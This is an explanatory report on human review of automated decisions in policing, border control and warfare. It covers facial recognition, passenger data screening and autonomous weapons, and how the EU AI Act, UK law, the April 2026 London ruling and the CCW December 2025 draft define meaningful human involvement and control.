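# Human review of automated decisions in policing and war, and how automated arrangements become hard to reverse

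## What a human-in-the-loop requirement is and what it is for

A human-in-the-loop requirement is a rule that a person must approve an automated system's proposal before it takes effect. Police forces, border agencies and armed forces often work under such rules because they use software to flag suspects, score travellers for risk and propose targets, and the software is sometimes wrong. The protection the rule provides depends on the stage at which the person is involved and what he or she can do at that stage.

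Suppose a shop camera records a theft. A detective picks a frame that shows the thief's face and sends it to the force's facial recognition unit. Software converts the face into a string of numbers, compares it with those for every photograph in a custody database, and returns the closest faces with a similarity score for each. Searching a stored image of an unknown person against a database after the event is called retrospective facial recognition. An examiner looks at the candidates and sends the detective one of them, or none. The detective checks where that man was on the day of the theft, a supervisor or a judge authorises an arrest, and two officers knock on his door. A person can stop the process at every one of these steps. Even at the door, the officers can decide not to arrest the man if he looks nothing like the picture. Other people shaped the result much earlier, when they chose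 whose photographs went into the database and how similar two faces must be before the software reports them.

Military target lists are produced and reviewed in a similar way. Software combines data about an area from drones, satellites and intercepted phone traffic, scores people or buildings by how closely they resemble known fighters or positions, and lists proposed targets. An intelligence analyst can check an entry against other sources, and a legal adviser can object to it. A commander has to judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. The pilot or drone operator, who may be the last person to see the place before the weapon arrives, can break off the attack. Here too, somebody decided in advance which traits count as signs of a fighter and what score puts a person on the list.

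An organisation could satisfy a rule that requires only a person's approval at any of these points, but the person can check much more at some points than at others. A pilot who sees a house but not the intelligence behind the strike cannot tell whether the man inside is the man on the list.

### In, on and out of the loop

People usually describe a person's role in an automated system by its relation to a "loop", the cycle that runs from data to decision to action. With a human in the loop, the system's output has no effect until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody intervenes. In *Losing Humanity* (2012), Human Rights Watch applied these categories to weapons and treated some weapons with a human on the loop as effectively out of the loop because the supervision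 is so limited. An autonomous weapon system, which selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it, may have a human supervisor or none. In *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), Human Rights Watch expects such weapons to be used in law enforcement too.

In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues that the Department of Defense should drop this vocabulary, partly because the label depends on where one draws the loop. His example is adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. If the loop is driving the car, the driver is in it, since she steers and switches the system on and off. If the loop is only the control of speed and distance, she is on it. The same is true of the target list. The commander is in the loop if it is drawn around the strike, but there may be nobody in it if it is drawn around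 the choice of which names the commander sees.

His other main complaint is that the label sets no standard for what the person does. The US Army's C-RAM gun system detects, tracks and shoots at incoming rockets and mortar rounds. An operator certifies the target, but has so little time that a former operator described the job as pressing the button that authorises the weapon to fire. Some critics would say that such an operator is out of the loop. If the targets were people on a list, a reviewer with the same few seconds could hardly check anything about them.

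Much of the software used in policing and war is decision support, meaning that it recommends, scores or flags but formally leaves the decision to a person. It can still decide in effect, because it controls what that person sees. An examiner given ten candidate faces, for example, never sees the others in the database. The reviewer may also have no other evidence to check the output against. If the screen shows only a name and a score of 94, he can agree, or disagree without a reason he could write down. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or its failure to flag something, over other available evidence, also makes reviewers more likely to defer to the software. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites the first known US arrest that resulted from faulty facial recognition, which Detroit police officers made by relying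 solely on a match that was clearly incorrect.

In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, the social psychologist Spatola (2026) warns policymakers not to confuse human presence with human judgment. Nominal review is formal human approval that does not change outcomes when the system is wrong. Meaningful review is done by someone who has the time, information, competence and authority to reject the output, and who does so when it is wrong.

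### Four purposes of review

Lawmakers seldom say what they want the human in the loop to do. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine possible roles, including preserving a job and serving as proof that somebody did something about the risk. Four purposes matter most for the cases in this report.

One purpose of human review is to catch errors. Michigan's unemployment agency ran a system called MIDAS that accused people of fraud and, if they did not answer, began to take their wages and tax refunds with no human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong. Crootof and colleagues report that where a person had reviewed the accusation, 44% were still wrong. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap is not an exact measure of the reviewers' effect. But review that leaves almost half of the accusations false is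 a poor safeguard. To catch errors, a reviewer needs information that does not come from the system.

**Using discretion in unusual cases.** Acting on a correct output can still be wrong. A face match may correctly identify a thief, but the thief is a child whom an adult sent into the shop. A man on a target list may be a fighter, but he is wounded and can no longer fight, so international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) protects him. Green writes that officials who apply general policy to individuals face two conflicting duties, to treat everyone alike and to respond to each person's circumstances. Software that follows fixed rules helps only with the first. To fulfil the second, a reviewer needs the authority to depart from a correct output.

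One purpose of requiring a human in the loop is to make someone legally responsible for an arrest or a strike. Crootof and colleagues accept that this can be fair if the person had the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. Without these, the reviewer becomes what Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", absorbing the blame as the front of a car absorbs a crash. In 2017 the US destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker in the Singapore Strait and ten sailors died. The Navy charged the captain with homicide. According to DiNapoli, federal accident investigators found that the design of the ship's new touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely, but nobody responsible for developing or deploying the system is known to have faced consequences.

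One purpose of requiring a human in the loop is to respect the person affected. On this view, a decision by software alone wrongs people by reducing them to a data record, even when the decision is accurate. Some people think a human decision-maker cures this simply by being human. Crootof and colleagues find a weaker version easier to accept, in which respect comes from what the reviewer does, such as considering the person's situation or letting them contest the result. A review on the legal site Jotwell cites the rule from the US Supreme Court case *Morgan v. United States* that the one who hears must be the one who decides. A suspect can have such a hearing, but a person on a target list gets none. For that person, the claim is only the position that DiNapoli quotes from an official of the International Committee of the Red Cross: "Decisions to kill, injure and destroy must remain with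 humans."

A review can serve one of these purposes and fail another. For example, an inspector might sign off every arrest that follows a face match after spending twenty seconds on a form that shows her a name and a score. She will catch almost no errors. If an arrest turns out to be wrong, she is clearly the responsible officer, but she hardly had a fair chance to get it right. Two examiners who compare the faces separately, without seeing the score or each other's answer, will probably catch more wrong matches. But they never hear the suspect's account, they cannot drop the case even if he is a frightened child, and if both of them err, it is unclear who answers for it. Whoever drafts a requirement has to name its purpose. Otherwise, as Crootof and colleagues point out, nobody can assess whether adding a person achieved anything.

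### Thresholds, false alerts and override rates

Judging whether a review catches errors takes some arithmetic. Live facial recognition, which compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist, is a simple example. The software computes a similarity score for each face, and someone sets the threshold score above which it raises a flag. A false alert is a flag on someone who is not the person the system indicates. A missed case is a wanted person who walks past without being flagged. Lowering the threshold reduces missed cases but increases false alerts, and raising it does the reverse.

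The base rate is the share of people in the crowd who are on the watchlist. The override rate is the share of outputs that reviewers reject or change. The table uses invented numbers and assumes that 10,000 people pass the camera. At the low threshold, the software flags one in 500 of the people who are not on the watchlist, and at the high threshold it flags one in 5,000.

| Invented setting | Correct alerts | Missed cases | False alerts | Override rate of a perfect reviewer |
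|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold, 10 wanted people in the crowd | 9 | 1 | 20 | 20 of 29 (69%) |
| High threshold, 10 wanted people | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| Low threshold, 1 wanted person | 1 | 0 | 20 | 20 of 21 (95%) |

The software and the threshold stay the same from the first row to the last. Only the base rate falls, and this makes nearly every alert false. A reviewer can therefore learn little from a low error rate per face about whether the alert in front of her is correct.

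The table also shows that no single override rate is right for every system. A rate of 5% would be alarming in the first row but might be fine for a system that seldom errs. Even a rate that matches the share of false alerts doesn't prove much about the quality of review, because a reviewer who rejects 20 of the 29 alerts at random has the same override rate as one who rejects the 20 false ones. A person who reviews only alerts also cannot catch the cases the system misses.

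In the retrospective search for the shop thief, the equivalent of the base rate is the chance that he is in the database. If police have never photographed him, every candidate the software returns is wrong, however high the score.

### Lock-in

An arrangement is locked in when it persists because leaving it has become difficult, even if a better one exists. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models how this happens. People choose between technologies that each improve as more people adopt them. A few early choices, possibly accidental, put one technology ahead. It then improves faster, which gives later users more reason to pick it, and its lead grows. The winner may not be the most efficient technology, and ordinary taxes or subsidies do not easily dislodge it.

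In *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, Crootof (2019) describes a legal form of lock-in in courts. When an institution translates its rules and procedures into code, bureaucratic inertia and lobbying can make the code as hard to change as a statute, and people are less likely to notice it. She predicts this effect rather than measuring it, but the mechanism is not specific to judges.

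Lock-in weakens human review because even a well-founded refusal has little effect when the organisation has no other way to do the work. When the examiner rejects a candidate, the detective needs another way to find the thief. If the force has closed the team that used to trace suspects by other means, the case stops, and a manager who counts solved cases has a reason to want fewer refusals. If examiners reject most of what a system produces, switching it off may be sensible, but an organisation that can no longer work without it cannot do that.

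### Where the requirement came from

European data protection law restricted automated decisions before the current debate about weapons began. Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive limited fully automated decisions about people. Its successor, the General Data Protection Regulation, restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing", and a parallel directive sets similar limits for police. Green argues that the word "solely" weakens the restriction because, read literally, it exempts any decision with even nominal human involvement. He surveyed 41 laws and policy documents on human oversight worldwide. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, fourteen stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input but did not define it precisely.

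The US Department of Defense issued a directive on autonomy in weapons in 2012. Human Rights Watch and IHRC (2013), the latter a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School, matched the directive's terms to the loop categories. The directive uses "human-supervised autonomous weapon system" for what others call a human-on-the-loop weapon, and its broader term "autonomous weapon system" covers weapons with and without a supervisor. DiNapoli notes that the word "loop" does not appear in the department's policy, although its officials use it.

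The phrase "meaningful human control" came from Article 36, a British campaign group. The British government had promised that weapons would always remain under human control. But its military doctrine described a drone that finds a target and waits for a person to authorise the attack, then called it "only a small technical step" to let the drone fire using its own sensors. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) replied that a promise of human control alone rules out nothing, since a person always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission. The group asked for meaningful human control over individual attacks, including at least: adequate information about the target, the surroundings and the weapon's effects; a positive action by a person to start the attack; and accountability for the outcome. A later briefing, Article 36 (2015), added that control must be more than pressing a button on a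 computer's instruction.

States have since discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. The Turkish outlet Anews reports that their 2026 review conference extended the work by two years and left open whether any new rules will be binding. As the group's phrase spread, UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, observed that people had begun to drop the words "over individual attacks", so the control might be over a whole weapon system or only some of its functions. A government can therefore promise meaningful human control without promising that anyone will consider each attack.

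## Establishing what the law requires in policing and border control

Laws on police software more often restrict what the police may decide without human involvement than order a person to check the software's output. When nobody takes a real part in a decision, the law treats it as automated, and the police then need specific legal authority or must give the person affected extra protection. A lawyer therefore has to work out what the reviewer must do, at what stage, and which cases are exempt. The answers can change within a single investigation. In the case of the shop thief, different rules apply to searching the custody database and to arresting the man whose record it returns.

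### European Union: decisions based solely on software

Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive, the police counterpart to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. Regulators have read "solely" less literally than Green feared. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) summarises the view of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. The ICO considers that the GDPR's strict conditions also cover decisions that a person merely rubber-stamps, and that reviewers should not routinely apply the system's recommendation. This advice concerned the GDPR, but it is a reasonable guide to the similar restriction on police.

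Routine agreement is a poor test by itself, because even a careful reviewer will rarely reject the output of an accurate system. A regulator would also need to know what each reviewer examined and how they responded when the output was wrong.

### Passenger data and the *Ligue des droits humains* ruling

The EU's Passenger Name Record (PNR) Directive sets a more direct rule for border agencies. Airlines send booking data to a national unit, where software checks passengers against police databases and profiles of suspicious travel. Officials must then review every positive match individually and by non-automated means, as the European Law Blog's *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive* notes.

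A Belgian case, *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), let the EU's Court of Justice decide what this review involves. The case challenged the validity of the whole directive, which the court upheld in June 2022, but only on a narrow reading. According to the court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), fundamental rights require that the directive's powers be limited to what is strictly necessary. For example, a member state can collect the data for flights inside the EU only if it faces a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable. The court also cut the storage period for ordinary passengers from five years to six months.

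Under the judgment, member states must set clear, precise and objective criteria that let officials verify whether a match is valid, as the commentary *A Directive altered beyond recognition* explains. The court also held that passengers must be able to decide "with full knowledge of the relevant facts" whether to go to court. According to the commentary, this probably means that the authorities must notify people about positive matches once the administrative procedure is over.

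Written criteria give a judge a standard for assessing the review. Suppose the software flags a passenger because she shares a surname and date of birth with a wanted woman. The criteria might tell the official to compare passport numbers and places of birth, and to reject the match if either differs. An official who skipped that step has plainly failed to do the review. Without criteria, the official could say that she looked at the match and it seemed right, and nobody could easily show otherwise. Such criteria are harder to write when the software flags a pattern of travel, because there is no wanted person to compare the passenger with.

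Civil liberties groups had hoped for a stronger ruling. EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, regretted in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* (2022) that the directive had survived. Individual review protects a passenger whom the software has wrongly flagged, but it does not limit the collection of everybody else's data.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for organisations that use "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes much police software. The EU has postponed these duties, and the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the first will apply from 2 December 2027. The Act excludes national security uses under Article 2(3).

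The European Commission's *Article 26*, the official online text on users' duties, requires an organisation to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, adds that an overseer must know enough about AI to notice when something may be wrong. These requirements cover who does the review more than how it is done. A well-trained examiner with full authority could still have only twenty seconds to check each face, although a lawyer might argue that "support" includes enough time.

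**Confirmation by two people.** The Act is more exact about remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance from their faces or other physical features. Under Article 14(5), nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The commentary *EU AI Act human oversight* reads "separately" as requiring two independent checks, so a supervisor's countersignature on an examiner's decision would not count. Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says the rule exists because an incorrect match can have serious consequences for the person. In the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the recital adds that the operator may be one of the two, that both may work for the same organisation, and that an automatic log of their confirmations can be enough. Such a log shows that two people confirmed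 the match, but not that the second formed her own view before seeing the first one's answer, so a force that wants independent checks has to design its software to ensure them.

The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A national parliament could therefore exempt much of the work of police and border agencies, which are among the most likely users of these systems, even though the same commentary calls these exemptions narrow.

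Article 26(10) of the EU AI Act requires police to get authorisation when they use retrospective facial recognition for a targeted search for someone suspected or convicted of a crime. The authorisation must come from a judge, or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to review by a court. Police can request it beforehand or up to 48 hours afterwards. If it is refused, they must stop at once and delete the personal data linked to that use.

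The authorisation requirement does not apply to the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. The search for the shop thief probably fits this exception because the detective has footage of the theft and does not know who the man is. She would then not need to ask a judge before searching the custody database. If she later wants to look for the same man in recordings from railway stations, she is searching for a known suspect and needs authorisation.

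Other limits apply in both situations. Police may not search in an untargeted way, without a link to a crime, a threat of one or a missing person. They must record each use in the case file. They may not take a decision with an adverse legal effect, such as an arrest, based solely on the system's output. Article 26(10) does not specify how much they need beyond that output. If an examiner only confirms the software's candidate, a defence lawyer could argue that the arrest still rests on the output alone, because the examiner compared the same two pictures and added no new evidence.

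**Live use.** Stricter conditions apply when police identify people in public places in real time. Under Article 5(3) (also reproduced by Mishcon de Reya), a judge or an independent administrative authority must authorise each use in advance. In an urgent case, police can start first if they request authorisation within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop and delete the data they collected, including the results, according to the European Commission's *Recital 35*. Here too, an adverse decision cannot be based solely on the output.

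A judge who authorises a deployment decides whether the police have a good enough reason to use the system in that place against those people. She does not check its alerts, so if the software flags the wrong person, only the officers who look at the alert can catch the mistake.

### United Kingdom: "meaningful human involvement"

British police used to work under a rule close to the EU's. The ICO's *Right not to be subject to automated decision-making*, guidance the regulator is now revising, describes that rule as a ban on significant decisions based solely on automated processing unless the law requires or authorises them. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it, and the new rule has been fully in force since 5 February 2026.

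The new test for policing is in the amended *Data Protection Act 2018*. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This answers Green's objection to the European wording, because adding a nominal reviewer no longer exempts a decision from the rules. The Act does not define "meaningful", but it requires whoever applies the test to consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The Secretary of State can also make regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, that declare particular kinds of involvement meaningful or not, and could use this power to approve or rule out a twenty-second sign-off.

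Police may not make a decision without meaningful human involvement if it uses sensitive data, which includes biometric data that identify a person, unless the person has explicitly consented or the law requires or authorises the decision. The old ban no longer applies to decisions that use only non-sensitive data. Police may automate these, but they must inform the person, hear their representations, provide human intervention on request and allow them to challenge the decision.

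Both rules apply only to decisions with an adverse legal effect or a similarly significant adverse effect. An arrest surely qualifies, but it is less clear whether a few minutes of questioning beside a camera van does.

Police can also withhold the safeguards for reasons including national security, public security and to avoid prejudicing the prevention, detection or investigation of crime. If they do, they must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. Suppose a system automatically marks a traveller for a search at every border crossing. If telling him would spoil an investigation, the police can keep it from him, but an officer must reconsider the decision. He may have been searched several times by then. The law firm Kennedys, in *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars*, advises clients to watch for guidance and court decisions on what "reasonably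 practicable" means.

### The regulator's test for a real review

The ICO has published the most detailed account of what "meaningful" requires. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM stands for automated decision-making) lists five things that the human should do or have:

- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
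- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as involvement. The organisation should record how the reviewer took part. The ICO's example of a sufficient review is a manager who receives an automatic alert about an employee's lateness, examines the attendance data and decides whether to issue a warning.

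The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes human involvement, which comes before a decision takes effect, from human intervention, which a person can request afterwards. By the time someone can request intervention, they may already have spent a night in a cell. A force cannot use a good appeals process to show that its original decisions had meaningful human involvement.

An inspector who approves arrests from a name and a score would fail this test. She has the authority to refuse, but she cannot consider the factors behind the match because she never sees the two photographs. Her approval would be a "token gesture", a phrase from the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, guidance drawn from its work on recruitment. Two examiners who compare the faces separately would come closer to passing if they could also stop the process.

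A police lawyer should use these criteria with some care. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) is a consultation draft and covers the UK GDPR, while police processing falls under a different part of the law with its own guide. The key phrase is the same in both, so the draft is good evidence of how the regulator might judge a police review, but it does not bind a court. It also does not require reviewers to be tested, so a force could meet the criteria on paper without finding out whether its examiners reject wrong matches.

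### The April 2026 ruling on live facial recognition

On 23 February 2024, a live facial recognition camera near London Bridge flagged Shaun Thompson, a community worker. The software had matched him to a picture of his brother, who was on the Metropolitan Police's watchlist. Officers stopped him, asked him to prove his identity and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give fingerprints. Thompson went to court with Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch. They lost, and the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) explains why.

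The claimants argued that the force's policy of September 2024 left officers too free to choose where, why and against whom to use live facial recognition, not that the technology is always unlawful. The European Convention on Human Rights allows the police to interfere with private life only "in accordance with the law", which means that the rules must be clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. An earlier claim on this basis succeeded in the *Bridges* case of 2020. According to Panopticon's *AI and Policing*, the Court of Appeal found that the policy of South Wales Police did not specify where the force would use the cameras or whom it would look for. That force had also failed to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

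The London force revised its policy after the *Bridges* judgment. The new version allows deployments only at crime or missing-person hotspots, for protective security at places such as major events, or where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be present. It sets criteria for the watchlist and requires senior authorisation. Officers must also assess whether each deployment is proportionate, including whether it might deter people from protesting. The claimants argued that parts of the policy could still justify cameras in more than half of London. The judges, who described the policy as "a far cry" from an officer's hunch, held that a power can be broad without being arbitrary and that these conditions together constrained this one enough.

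The ruling gives little guidance on how well anyone must check an alert. Officers examine the images after a match and decide what to do, but the dispute was about the decision to deploy the cameras. The claimants did not challenge the policy's proportionality or bring a claim under the equality duty that had mattered in *Bridges*, and the court excluded expert reports on how widely and effectively the police used the technology. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, thinks the narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered. A force therefore can't rely on the judgment to show that its officers review alerts meaningfully. Big Brother Watch is seeking support for an appeal (*Facial recognition fight support the appeal*).

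The law also lets police forces set their own threshold for a facial recognition alert. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* reports that the London and South Wales forces use 0.64, as the National Physical Laboratory recommends. South Wales officers need a full written rationale to lower it. Essex Police uses another supplier's software and chose a threshold of 55, which may not be comparable with 0.64. Lowering the threshold gives officers more false alerts to catch, but does not require a judge's approval.

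### United States: state frameworks and corroboration

American states, including Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana, have been writing their own rules for government AI. These four combine inventories of AI systems and impact assessments with central governance bodies and duties of human review, according to a brief from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, cited in Spatola's article on human oversight. A police lawyer in one of these states still has to check whether the review duty covers law enforcement and what it requires the reviewer to do. Spatola thinks such rules tend to focus on whether a person can technically intervene, rather than the harder question of whether the agency's workload and targets leave that person room to think.

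Civil liberties groups also want police to be required to have other evidence before they act on a facial recognition match. In *Facial recognition technology keeps making the same mistakes*, Ojo argues for this requirement on behalf of INCLO, an international network of civil liberties organisations, and adds that courts should exclude evidence from searches that police did not disclose. The article relies on the American Civil Liberties Union's list of fourteen wrongful arrests in the United States. In at least seven of them, police had put the person in a photo lineup because the software had flagged them.

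A lineup built around a facial recognition match is weak corroboration. The software searches for people who look like the culprit, so a witness may pick the wrong person because of the same resemblance that produced the match. For corroboration to work, drafters should require evidence that does not depend on the resemblance, such as phone records or stolen goods, and state that a lineup built on the match is not enough.

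### Urgent work and the exemptions

Police have good reason to worry about slow procedures, because a wanted man who walks past a camera may be out of reach within a minute. In *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*, Gikay (2026), a law lecturer at Brunel University, warns that campaigners will ask for "unjustifiable red tape, excessive restrictions and unworkable standards" that make the technology ineffective. He points out that the Metropolitan Police arrested over 900 wanted people with live facial recognition in a single year, and argues that bans would also have prevented forces from gathering the evidence needed to regulate it well. He would let officers keep authorising ordinary deployments internally, but would require an independent body to approve specified deployments that need closer scrutiny. The Metropolitan Police Commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley,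 said after the April judgment that the existing safeguards are strong, as reported in Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*.

The 900 arrests show that the cameras find wanted people, but judging a two-person rule requires knowing how many of those people would have escaped if a second officer had checked each alert. European law also allows for urgency more than the objection suggests. Police can start a live deployment up to 24 hours before asking a judge for authorisation, and a retrospective search up to 48 hours before. Once authorised, they do not need the judge's approval for each alert.

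The civil liberties argument is that the exemptions cover most of what the police do, and some provisions support it. Nearly any investigator can say that telling a suspect about an automated decision would prejudice the investigation, so the British exemption for crime could become routine. The person affected would then not know there was anything to contest, and only the police force would know whether it had carried out the promised reconsideration. The European exemption from the two-person rule has a similar weakness, because the governments that run the police can also propose the laws that relax the rule.

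The objection is less convincing for Article 26(10). Police don't need a judge's approval for a first search for an unknown suspect, but they must record it and cannot arrest someone on the output alone. This limit on arrests gives less protection if courts accept a quick second look at the same photograph as something more than the output, because police could then satisfy the rule with a nominal review.

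The table lists who must review under each of the main rules, what powers they have, and what follows if the review is empty.

| Rule | Who must review | Powers | If the review is empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU passenger data (PNR Directive) | An official, for each positive match | Can reject the match, using objective written criteria | The match has not had the review the directive requires, and the passenger can go to court |
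| AI Act, Article 14(5), biometric identification | Two competent people, separately | Either can withhold confirmation | Nobody may act on the match, unless the law enforcement or border exemption applies |
| AI Act, Article 26(10), retrospective search | A judge or administrative authority for targeted searches; police before any arrest | The authority can refuse the search; police can decline to act on the match | An arrest based solely on the output is unlawful |
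| AI Act, Article 5(3), live use | A judge or independent administrative authority | Can refuse the deployment, which must then stop | Article 5(3) sets no test for how closely the authority must look; an adverse decision still cannot rest solely on the output |
| UK, decision using sensitive data | A person with meaningful involvement | Can change the decision before it takes effect | The decision is unlawful without explicit consent or legal authority |
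| UK, decision using other data | A person with meaningful involvement | Can change the decision before it takes effect | The decision counts as solely automated, and the police must provide the four safeguards or reconsider it under an exemption |
| Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy | Officers who examine each alert | Can decide not to stop the person | The April 2026 ruling did not settle this |

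## Establishing what is required for the use of force in war

International humanitarian law has no general rule that a person must check software's output, though policing is often subject to such rules. It sets conditions that every attack must meet, whatever the weapon, and people are needed to make sure that the attack meets them. States disagree about whether autonomous weapons need further rules.

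### What a commander has to judge

Distinction means directing attacks only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precautions are the feasible steps that spare civilians, such as verifying the target, choosing a less destructive weapon and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

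These rules can be hard to follow in advance when the weapon is a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. In an invented example, a commander sends one over 25 square kilometres of farmland for two hours to destroy mobile rocket launchers. The weapon compares its camera images with stored pictures of launchers and dives when the match is good enough, without anyone's approval. At take-off, only enemy troops are in the area. Seventy minutes later, a launcher parks beside a farmhouse where a family has just taken shelter.

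Here, distinction depends on the recognition software. The commander needs to know how often it mistakes a crane lorry for a launcher in that day's light and weather. Proportionality is harder to leave to the weapon. A launcher that is about to fire on a town justifies more risk to civilians than one that has run out of rockets, and the family's arrival increases the expected harm. The software only matches shapes, so the commander has to weigh all this at take-off, for every launcher the weapon might find. She can do so honestly only if she has good reason to expect civilians to stay away for two hours. As a precaution, she could have an officer watch the video feed and call the munition back if necessary. Whether that is feasible depends partly on the enemy, who may jam the link.

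The UN human rights office has raised concerns about whether machines can make such complex assessments, A News reports. States have provisionally agreed that the duty to make them falls on people. In the *Rolling text*, a December 2025 draft from the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), they accepted that humanitarian law imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines", and that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine.

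The duty stays with people for practical as well as moral reasons. After an unlawful strike, a court can try a commander and a state can pay compensation. If the duty passed to the weapon, which cannot be punished, no one would be accountable. The principle also stops a commander from excusing a strike by saying that the software chose the target. But it does not settle how much she must know or be able to do. Without an answer, she could become what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", held responsible for a strike she had no means of stopping.

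### Three standards applied to one weapon

Article 36 first framed meaningful human control as applying to individual attacks and requiring adequate information, a positive action by a person and accountability. A strict reading rules out the munition as described. The dive beside the farmhouse is an individual attack, nobody took a positive action to start it, and the commander's information about the surroundings was seventy minutes old. Meeting the standard would require an operator to look at each target over a video link and confirm it, which would put a human in the loop.

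A defence ministry might reply that the whole two-hour mission is the attack and the take-off is the positive action. Even then, the commander would need adequate information about the surroundings, which she might have for empty desert but probably not for farmland where people come and go.

Under this standard, an investigator can check whether a named person confirmed the target. But a force that expects jamming will see a rule requiring a video link as a ban on the weapon. And an operator who has as little time as the C-RAM gunner could confirm every target without examining any of them, so the positive action alone is weak evidence that anyone reviewed the target.

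The United States uses softer wording. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires these systems to be designed so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. When the department last revised the directive, in 2023, an official called the update "a clarification, not a major change", according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023).

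Judgment, unlike control, can end at take-off. A commander who studied the farmland, knew the software's test results and chose the two-hour limit has exercised judgment. The department could consider that level appropriate even though nobody was watching when the family arrived, or it could decide that farmland needs closer supervision than desert. One reason to keep the phrase flexible is that it has to cover both guns that fire at incoming rockets within seconds and drones that can wait for hours. But an outside reviewer can't tell from the phrase alone which level the munition needs. The sentence also sets a requirement for the weapon's design, so a weapon that allows careful judgment meets it even if a hasty commander exercises none.

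The directive also requires rigorous verification of hardware and software. It does not apply to mines, manually steered munitions, or systems that are not weapons. Software that only proposes a target list therefore seems to fall outside it, although a wrong entry on the list can also lead to civilian deaths.

The CCW group's phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", combines the two ideas. Delegations were still debating its meaning in September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). On its own, the phrase would leave the munition's status about as unclear as the American phrase does, because someone must decide what the context requires. The group's December draft narrowed that decision with a list of measures. Under these measures, the commander could probably use the munition without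 anyone confirming the target, as long as she had limited the mission tightly enough to anticipate its effects.

### The December 2025 draft, measure by measure

The draft covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. It applies to the munition, even though the commander chose the type of target in advance, but not to a target list that people approve and pilots act on. According to HeadTopics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*, a repost of an article from the German technology site heise, the talks still do not cover AI target selection of the kind the Israeli army has used in Gaza.

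The draft prohibits the use of any autonomous weapon that cannot comply with humanitarian law, or whose effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires. If the commander had no idea how the munition would behave over farmland, she would not be allowed to use it. For weapons that pass this test, the draft recommends measures that it says states "should" take.

States should restrict the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a weapon can carry out on its own. Each limit reduces what the commander has to predict. If launchers are the only permitted targets, she has to consider what else looks like a launcher. If the weapon operates for two hours rather than two weeks, she can rely on recent information about where civilians are. A cap on the number of attacks hardly affects a munition with one warhead, but it matters if she releases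 fifty at once. The draft sets no figures, so even a month over an entire province would count as a limit. The constraint comes from the accompanying requirement that the people responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects.

A separate measure would confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to "military objects". Taken literally, this limit would keep the weapon from targeting soldiers, but the draft does not prohibit weapons that target people.

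Under this measure, states should ensure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Because of the "or", a munition that destroys itself after two hours satisfies the measure, even if nobody can deactivate it when a family arrives after seventy minutes. Requiring a human on the loop would take "and" instead of "and/or".

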